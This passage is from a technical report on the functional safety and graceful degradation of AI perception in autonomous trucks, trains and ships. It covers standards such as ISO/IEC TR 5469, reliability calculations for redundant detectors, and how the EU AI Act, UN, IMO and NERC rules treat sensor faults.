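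For a Class II network that triggers the brakes, the report calls for "an appropriate set of requirements", which engineers must work out for each application. According to the report, no suitable methods for Class III were known when it appeared in January 2024. Except at level D, the scheme allows only offline training during development. A truck's safety-related network could therefore not adapt to a failing sensor by learning in service.

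The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this into requirements. A joint group of AI and functional-safety experts is writing it in three parts. The latest catalogue entries list none of them as published.

| Part | Content | Latest recorded status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements | Registered in May 2024, still a project in May 2026 |
| 2 | Guidance | Still a project in May 2026 |
| 3 | Examples of application | Committee draft, comment period closed on 11 April 2026 |

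Project listings from Germany's standards body (DIN's *Artificial intelligence*) give the status of Parts 1 and 2, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* gives that of Part 3. A committee draft can still change considerably. The British catalogue still listed TR 5469 as current in August 2026, so it remains the published reference for now.

### May a learned component carry a safety function?

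Engineers can keep the learned component outside the safety function and surround it with conventional protection, as in the Simplex designs. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) takes this approach with a monitor called FAME, which acts as the safety mechanism under ISO 26262. If FAME detects a failure of the AI, it triggers a transition to a safe state. Engineers then have to verify the monitor instead of the network.

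This approach is convincing when the monitor can check the network's output, but the monitor must be very reliable. If the network makes a dangerous error once every 1,000 hours and the target is 10⁻⁷ per hour, the monitor can miss at most one in 10,000 of those errors. To detect a person the network has missed, the monitor also needs its own detector, like the LiDAR program in Perception Simplex.

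*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes giving the AI a share of the permitted rate of dangerous failures, like any other component. Engineers would weight its errors by importance and allow for statistical uncertainty. But demonstrating very low rates takes an enormous amount of testing. The error rate is also valid only for the conditions in the test, and a sensor fault changes those conditions.

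In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Adler and Klaes (2022) doubt that the SIL approach can work for machine learning. IEC 61508 links each level to a list of proven measures against software faults, but no comparable list exists for trained networks. They instead propose assurance cases, in which developers argue that their particular system is safe. This approach is more flexible but relies more on the reviewer's judgement.

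#### A calculation for freight trains

Gleirscher and colleagues try to combine learned detection with a numerical target. They consider driverless freight trains travelling at up to 120 km/h and allow 10⁻⁷ missed obstacles per hour, the upper limit of SIL 3. Each of the system's three detection modules has two channels with separate cameras, one using a neural network and the other conventional image processing. The train brakes as soon as any of the six channels reports an obstacle.

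They assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles. If the misses are independent, one module misses 0.04² = 0.0016 of them. With two obstacles or episodes of degraded data a day, the rate for three modules is

(2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is almost 300 times better than the target, but the result depends almost entirely on the channels failing independently. Suppose one obstacle in 20 is hard to see, and each channel misses 80% of these and none of the others. Each channel still misses 4% of obstacles overall, but all six miss the same obstacle 0.05 × 0.8⁶ ≈ 1.3% of the time. That gives about 10⁻³ misses per hour, about 10,000 times the target.

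Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test of independence that compares which pixels each channel used for its decision. The test could reveal that two channels rely on the same details. But channels that use different pixels could still both miss the same dark shape, and to meet the target at this obstacle rate, the system can miss no more than about one obstacle in 800,000.

For fog, snow and sandstorms, the calculation assumes that at least one channel detects the bad images and stops the train. The analysis does not count the unnecessary stops caused by braking whenever any channel raises an alarm. If each channel had one false alarm per 100 hours, these would stop the train about every 17 hours.

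#### Where this leaves the dispute

Engineers once had similar doubts about programmable controllers. In the 1980s, according to Lundteigen, many trusted hard-wired relays more because software was less transparent, could hide faults for years and was too easy to change. Standards and better methods eventually made programmable safety systems routine. The same may happen with AI, but engineers could write down and review what a programmable controller was supposed to do. For a network that recognises people, training examples replace much of that specification.

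Until better methods exist, the strongest design uses conventional checks to constrain the network wherever they can detect the hazard, and a safety case to justify relying on the network elsewhere. For example, a truck could use a verified LiDAR detector for large obstacles nearby and brakes that engage when power fails. Its safety case would still have to justify trusting the network to recognise a person whom the simple detector cannot find. If the LiDAR fails, the safety case has to justify relying on the network for more hazards, which is easier with a lower speed limit.

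### Train drivers as a benchmark

Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, point out that European approval rules allow a driverless train to be compared with a similar system that is already acceptably safe, and that a human driver can serve as this reference. The train therefore does not necessarily need a detector that misses only one obstacle in 800,000, because human drivers miss obstacles far more often than that.

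Researchers collected 711 measurements from 43 qualified drivers in two simulators. As the drivers travelled along straight track at 40, 100 or 160 km/h, cubes 90 or 180 centimetres wide appeared on or beside the track about 800 metres ahead. The drivers sounded the horn when they saw a cube, and the researchers recorded their reaction times and distances.

The conditions probably favoured the drivers, who were expecting cubes and saw far more obstacles than they would on a normal shift. The published data omits how many cubes they missed entirely. With only 15 to 25 measurements for each combination of conditions, it provides little information about rare slow reactions, which may matter most for safety.

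Tagiew and Balaji also collect results from German field experiments on real tracks, in which drivers typically detected a person from 240 metres by day but from less than 60 metres at night. With a reaction time of 1 second and a deceleration of 0.7 m/s², the braking formula used earlier gives a stopping distance of 240 metres at about 63 km/h and 60 metres at about 31 km/h. At 100 km/h, a train whose driver sees a person at 240 metres still hits them at almost 80 km/h.

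An analysis of accidents in one European region found that drivers could avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility and 12% in all conditions. These percentages are not detection rates, since a driver may see an obstacle and still be unable to stop in time. Similarly, a computer that detects nearly every obstacle prevents few accidents if it detects them too late.

Reading railway signals needs its own benchmark. *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (H, McD and colleagues, 2025) reports that British practice requires drivers to have a view of each signal for 4 to 8 seconds before passing it. At 125 mph (about 200 km/h), that is 220 to 440 metres. In the paper's test, a detector trained on a public railway dataset produced no valid detections in images of signals 400 metres away, probably because the dataset has lower-resolution images and focuses on other tasks.

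The train driver is a better benchmark for the learned detector than a safety integrity level (SIL), because researchers can measure the driver and the detector under the same conditions. The comparison should cover each combination of speed, light, contrast and object size, since a single average would hide differences between them. The train's hardware and its rules for changing mode can still have a SIL, because conventional methods work for them.

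Tests should repeat the comparison with sensors switched off. Suppose a train that has lost its LiDAR can still detect a person reliably at 150 metres, day and night. That is much less than a human driver's range by day, but more than a driver's range at night. With the braking figures above, the train could stop within that distance from about 50 km/h. Seeing farther than a driver who sees only 60 metres ahead in the dark would be a poor reason to let it run faster.

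## Laws and official guidance for infrastructure

Operators must follow a functional-safety standard such as IEC 61508 only when a law, a regulator or a contract requires it. Laws on AI and automated vehicles bind directly, but several of the relevant ones do not apply yet. Government agencies also publish non-binding advice.

### Advice on AI in operational technology

The most direct official advice on graceful degradation is the voluntary guidance *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine agencies from seven countries issued in December 2025. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with Australia's cyber security centre and the other agencies. Operational technology means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment. Most of the examples come from industrial plants, but the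 agencies also mention systems that automate the flow of vehicle traffic.

They recommend failsafe mechanisms that let AI systems "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations". Operators should set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for example when the AI's outputs fall below a performance or safety limit. Operators should also work out how to bypass or replace the AI, and include this in their safety procedures and incident plans.

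This advice suits a learned traffic-signal controller, because a fixed timetable of green phases can replace it within minutes. It is harder to follow for a truck without a driver's cab, which has no manual controls on board and may have no older automation to return to. The truck's "non-AI system" has to be a backup controller or a remote driver, and both need working sensors.

The agencies leave the thresholds to operators but recommend comparing false alarms with real faults. Suppose a truck's LiDAR fails once per 1,000 hours and the fault detector raises one false alarm per 100 hours. Even if the detector catches every fault, ten out of eleven alarms are false. An operator who took the truck out of service at every alarm would lose far more work to false alarms than to LiDAR faults.

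The agencies also advise limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a human is involved. A remote operator may need about 10 seconds to respond, which is too slow for approving each braking command but fast enough for slower decisions, such as a return to normal mode after a repair. The agencies also say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". That would rule out letting LLM-RCO, the language-model system described earlier, make the final decision after a camera fault.

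Under the guidance, operators should seek contracts that let them switch off AI features, and should ask suppliers whether the product can run without a constant internet connection. They should also train staff to check the AI against other sensors and to keep the manual skills they will need when the AI fails.

CISA and its partners acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly suit office and business systems. The three standards documents they cite, all from the European standards body ETSI, deal with cybersecurity. Operators who follow the guidance therefore have to set performance thresholds without a suitable standard to draw on. TS 22440 may eventually help, but it is unfinished.

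### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding and places its main technical requirements on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is among the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. It is also high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by a law listed in Annex I and needs a third-party safety assessment.

#### Infrastructure uses in Annex III

According to the Austrian regulator RTR, the infrastructure section of Annex III to the EU's AI Act covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It does not list railways, ports or waterways, so a port company can be a critical entity under the EU's 2022 resilience directive while its AI falls outside this section.

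The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the meaning of "safety component" in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples on each side of the line.

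| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the traffic lights | AI that analyses traffic flow but does not change the signals |
| AI that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges and quaysides | AI that predicts when infrastructure will need maintenance |
| AI used as a pressure sensor in a water network | AI that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline |
| AI that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load or shutdown | AI that detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check |

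Rodrigues and Azevedo's learned traffic-signal controller would be high-risk under the first example. The two grid examples are so similar that a supplier could hardly tell which one describes its product. In another example, the Commission lists gridlock and blocked ambulances among the dangers of a failed traffic-control system. By that reasoning, a controller that stops traffic whenever a fault occurs is not necessarily safe.

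These examples are based on the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (May 2026), which state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. In its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald calls the infrastructure category a "narrow gateway" because a system has to meet several conditions at once.

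#### Article 15 on faults

Article 15 contains the act's main rule on sensor faults. It requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings (European Commission, *Article 15*). Providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. They may use redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". Redundancy is therefore optional, and a provider can argue that other measures are enough.

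Providers must also declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but Article 15 does not require a separate figure for the loss of each sensor. The supplier of a detector like MambaFusion could declare the 74.9% the detector scores with cameras and LiDAR, although it scores only about 50% without LiDAR. Article 13 partly addresses this by requiring the instructions to describe foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy, which surely include a failed LiDAR, but neither article sets a minimum accuracy.

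Article 15 requires the provider of a system that keeps learning in service to reduce the risk that biased outputs will distort the system's future inputs. This applies to a traffic controller that keeps learning from its queue detectors, since a broken detector would distort what the controller learns.

Article 15 also requires resilience against outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, including through inputs designed to make a model err. Spoofed satellite signals arguably fall under this rule because they are false inputs that an outsider sends on purpose. Accidental interference or a bridge blocking the signal would fall under the general rule on faults.

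The act and the joint guidance have different aims after a fault. *Recital 75*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms for safely interrupting operation when certain anomalies occur. CISA and its partners want critical operations to continue. A terminal truck that parks itself after losing one LiDAR is consistent with the recital, but if the whole fleet did so at once, the terminal would stop operating, contrary to the agencies' aim.

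#### Vehicles, trains and machinery

Of the products listed in Annex I of the AI Act, only those in Section A are directly subject to Article 15. The amended list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* places motor vehicles, the rail system, marine equipment and machinery in Section B. For these products, the Act itself provides little more than the classification and a framework for real-world tests. The requirements are meant to apply to manufacturers later, through separate laws for each sector.

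Machinery, which the 2026 amendments moved from Section A to Section B, has the clearest deadline. The Commission must add AI requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation that reflect those of the AI Act, including Article 15, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. For trains and road vehicles, the amending regulation says only that sector laws will incorporate such requirements "in due course".

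The lists leave out some machines. The rail directive in Annex I does not cover metros or trams, and Annex I does not include the EU's law on inland vessels. An autonomous water taxi based on the research vessel Solgenia could therefore rely on a trained network to avoid collisions without being subject to Article 15 through Annex I. A translation tool that helps a control centre talk to drivers, however, is high-risk by the Commission's examples.

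#### When the requirements apply

Most high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendments postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. A traffic-signal controller in service in December 2026 does not yet have to comply with Article 15.

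If a provider puts the first unit of a model on the market before the relevant date, it can go on selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities, which should include many traffic controllers, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It is unclear whether retraining a fusion network counts as a significant change. For safety, it should, because a retrained network can respond differently to the same sensor fault.

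### Rules for automated driving

The United Nations produced two sets of rules on automated driving in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) described them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The vote in Geneva made neither directly binding on manufacturers.

Participating countries can write Global Technical Regulation No. 26 into their own law, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains. Until a country does so, its manufacturers have no duty to follow the regulation. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) reports that Canada expects to update its vehicle standards in the coming years.

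The other is UN Regulation No. 185, under which authorities will approve vehicles and recognise each other's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of the draft on 30 July 2026. It becomes law for them unless more than a fifth object within six months, so it was still a draft in early December. Countries that object, or that give notice that they will not apply it yet, are exempt. GlobalAutoRegs lists cars, buses and goods vehicles of every size among the vehicles it covers. It does not cover trains, vessels or machines that never need road approval.

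The global regulation builds on earlier UN guidelines, which set out what should happen after a sensor fault. An automated driving system should detect faults that compromise its driving. If a fault does not significantly reduce its performance, it may continue, provided it responds safely. If it can no longer drive, it has to either hand over to a user who is ready to take control or bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, notes that the new rules also cover vehicles with no such user. The software in those vehicles therefore has to reach that condition by itself.

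This approach allows degraded modes but does not specify them. The manufacturer proposes the limits, such as how much range a truck must keep or how slowly it must drive after losing a LiDAR, and the approval authority judges whether the evidence supports them. Vehicles must also record safety-relevant data, which should give investigators better records of sensor faults than they have now.

China is replacing its voluntary standard for automated driving, GB/T 44721-2024, with a mandatory one. Under the voluntary standard, a system should already monitor itself for failures and, when it cannot continue, request a takeover or carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. The main difference is that manufacturers will not be able to sell vehicles that violate the mandatory standard. Both the Chinese and the UN rules are for road vehicles, so they apply to port trucks mainly when those trucks leave the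 terminal.

### Ships and the loss of satellite positioning

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, is introducing its code for autonomous ships in two stages. It planned to adopt a voluntary code in May 2026 and bring a mandatory one into force on 1 January 2032. The code is for cargo ships, so it would not cover a water taxi or a small harbour vessel.

Under the code, designers define an operational envelope, similar to a road vehicle's operational design domain, and fallback states for a ship that cannot stay within it. The code rightly does not require the ship to stop, because a stopped ship can drift. It leaves the choice of fallback to the designers and the authorities that approve the ship.

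Official advice on satellite navigation is more specific about the fault, but not about how to respond. On 1 October 2026, the UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency issued Guidance Note 719 on interference with GNSS. The agency encourages shipowners, ports and others to review their contingency plans and avoid relying entirely on GPS for safe navigation, according to Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026). Alternatives to satellite positioning are under development, but many are unlikely to be widely available soon, so operators have to prepare with the radar, cameras and procedures they already have.

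The advice matters to ports as much as to ships. UK government research from 2023 estimated that a seven-day GNSS outage would cost the country's maritime industry £1.5 billion, with port operations accounting for £1.31 billion and shipping for £183 million. The guidance note does not require a port to keep any particular share of its trucks or cranes working during an outage.

### Why US grid rules hardly touch the problem

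The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding standards for the large power grids of the United States, and companies that violate them can face fines. One of these standards, BAL-005, requires the frequency meters that operators use to balance supply and demand to be available at least 99.95% of each year, which allows about 4.4 hours without them. Operators must also receive flags that mark missing or invalid data. EOP-008 requires a plan for moving to backup control within two hours if a control centre is lost.

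The quality flags resemble the separate health signal that a learned controller needs. But NERC's standards regulate the measurements, the staff and the condition of the grid, and leave the choice of control software to the operator. They contain no test of how a trained network behaves when it loses an input. They also do not cover a camera that has to replace a LiDAR, because grid controllers use voltage, current and frequency.

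### One port truck under these rules

One hypothetical case is a driverless container truck that works inside a terminal in the EU. It has seven LiDARs as well as cameras, radar and a satellite receiver, and a trained fusion network triggers its brakes. The manufacturer first sells this model in September 2028, after the AI Act's requirements for both classes of high-risk system have started to apply. One of the truck's LiDARs then fails during a shift.

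The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, is likely to be the main law for port trucks. EU vehicle law does not require road approval for vehicles built mainly for use in ports, so manufacturers can supply these trucks as machinery. The regulation requires that faults in control systems not create hazards, and that autonomous mobile machines have a supervisory function that lets a person stop them remotely.

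The new AI requirements will apply only if the truck's AI is high-risk, which depends on whether the truck needs a third-party assessment. The Machinery Regulation requires one for machine-learning safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A network that adapts during operation clearly fits that description. It is less clear whether the description covers a network that finishes learning before delivery, which is the safer and more common design. The manufacturer should settle this early, because it determines whether a rule like Article 15 applies to the truck.

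| Rule or advice | Does it apply inside the terminal? | What it contributes after the LiDAR fault |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Yes, binding | The fault must not create a hazard |
| AI requirements added to that regulation | Only if the AI is high-risk | Resilience to faults, in wording the Commission has to supply |
| AI Act, Annex III | Probably not, as the truck does not manage public road traffic | Nothing |
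| EU directive on critical entities | Yes, if the state has designated the terminal operator | A duty to limit disruption and recover from incidents |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | No | Nothing |
| CISA's joint guidance | As voluntary advice | A threshold for non-AI control and a plan for bypassing the AI |
| UK advice on GNSS loss | No, but its content is useful | Nothing for a LiDAR, but contingency plans for satellite positioning |
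| IMO code and NERC standards | No | Nothing |

If the truck also carries containers along a public road to a depot, as in the Antwerp pilot, it needs approval as a road vehicle, and UN Regulation No. 185 would become relevant once it is in force and the EU applies it. The truck would also need a fallback that works in ordinary traffic, where stopping in its lane is more dangerous than in a fenced terminal. A separate AI system that monitors the quay for heavy loads would be high-risk under Annex III, according to the Commission's example, even though the truck on the same quay is not.

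None of these rules specifies how much work the truck must still do after a fault. In the first section's example, the truck's retention was 0.85 with one failed LiDAR and 0.60 with three. A truck that parks safely at the first fault has a retention of 0 but could still satisfy every binding safety rule in the table. Only the directive on critical entities deals with continuity of service, and it sets no figure for a truck or a fleet.

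The operator therefore has to set the level, preferably in the purchase contract. The figure should cover the fleet as well as the single truck. Suppose 100 healthy trucks move 4,000 containers a shift and the terminal needs 3,000 to keep its ships on schedule. The required retention is

R_min = 3,000 / 4,000 = 0.75

If 20 of the 100 trucks stop and the rest work normally, the terminal still moves 3,200 containers. If GNSS interference slows all 100 trucks to a retention of 0.60, every truck keeps running but the terminal moves only 2,400. The contract could require the whole fleet to sustain a retention of at least 0.75 for a stated time during a GNSS outage, and require the supplier to demonstrate this by fault injection before delivery. It should also specify when trucks must stop even if the fleet then misses the target, so that the supplier cannot meet the target by letting trucks drive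 with too little sensing.
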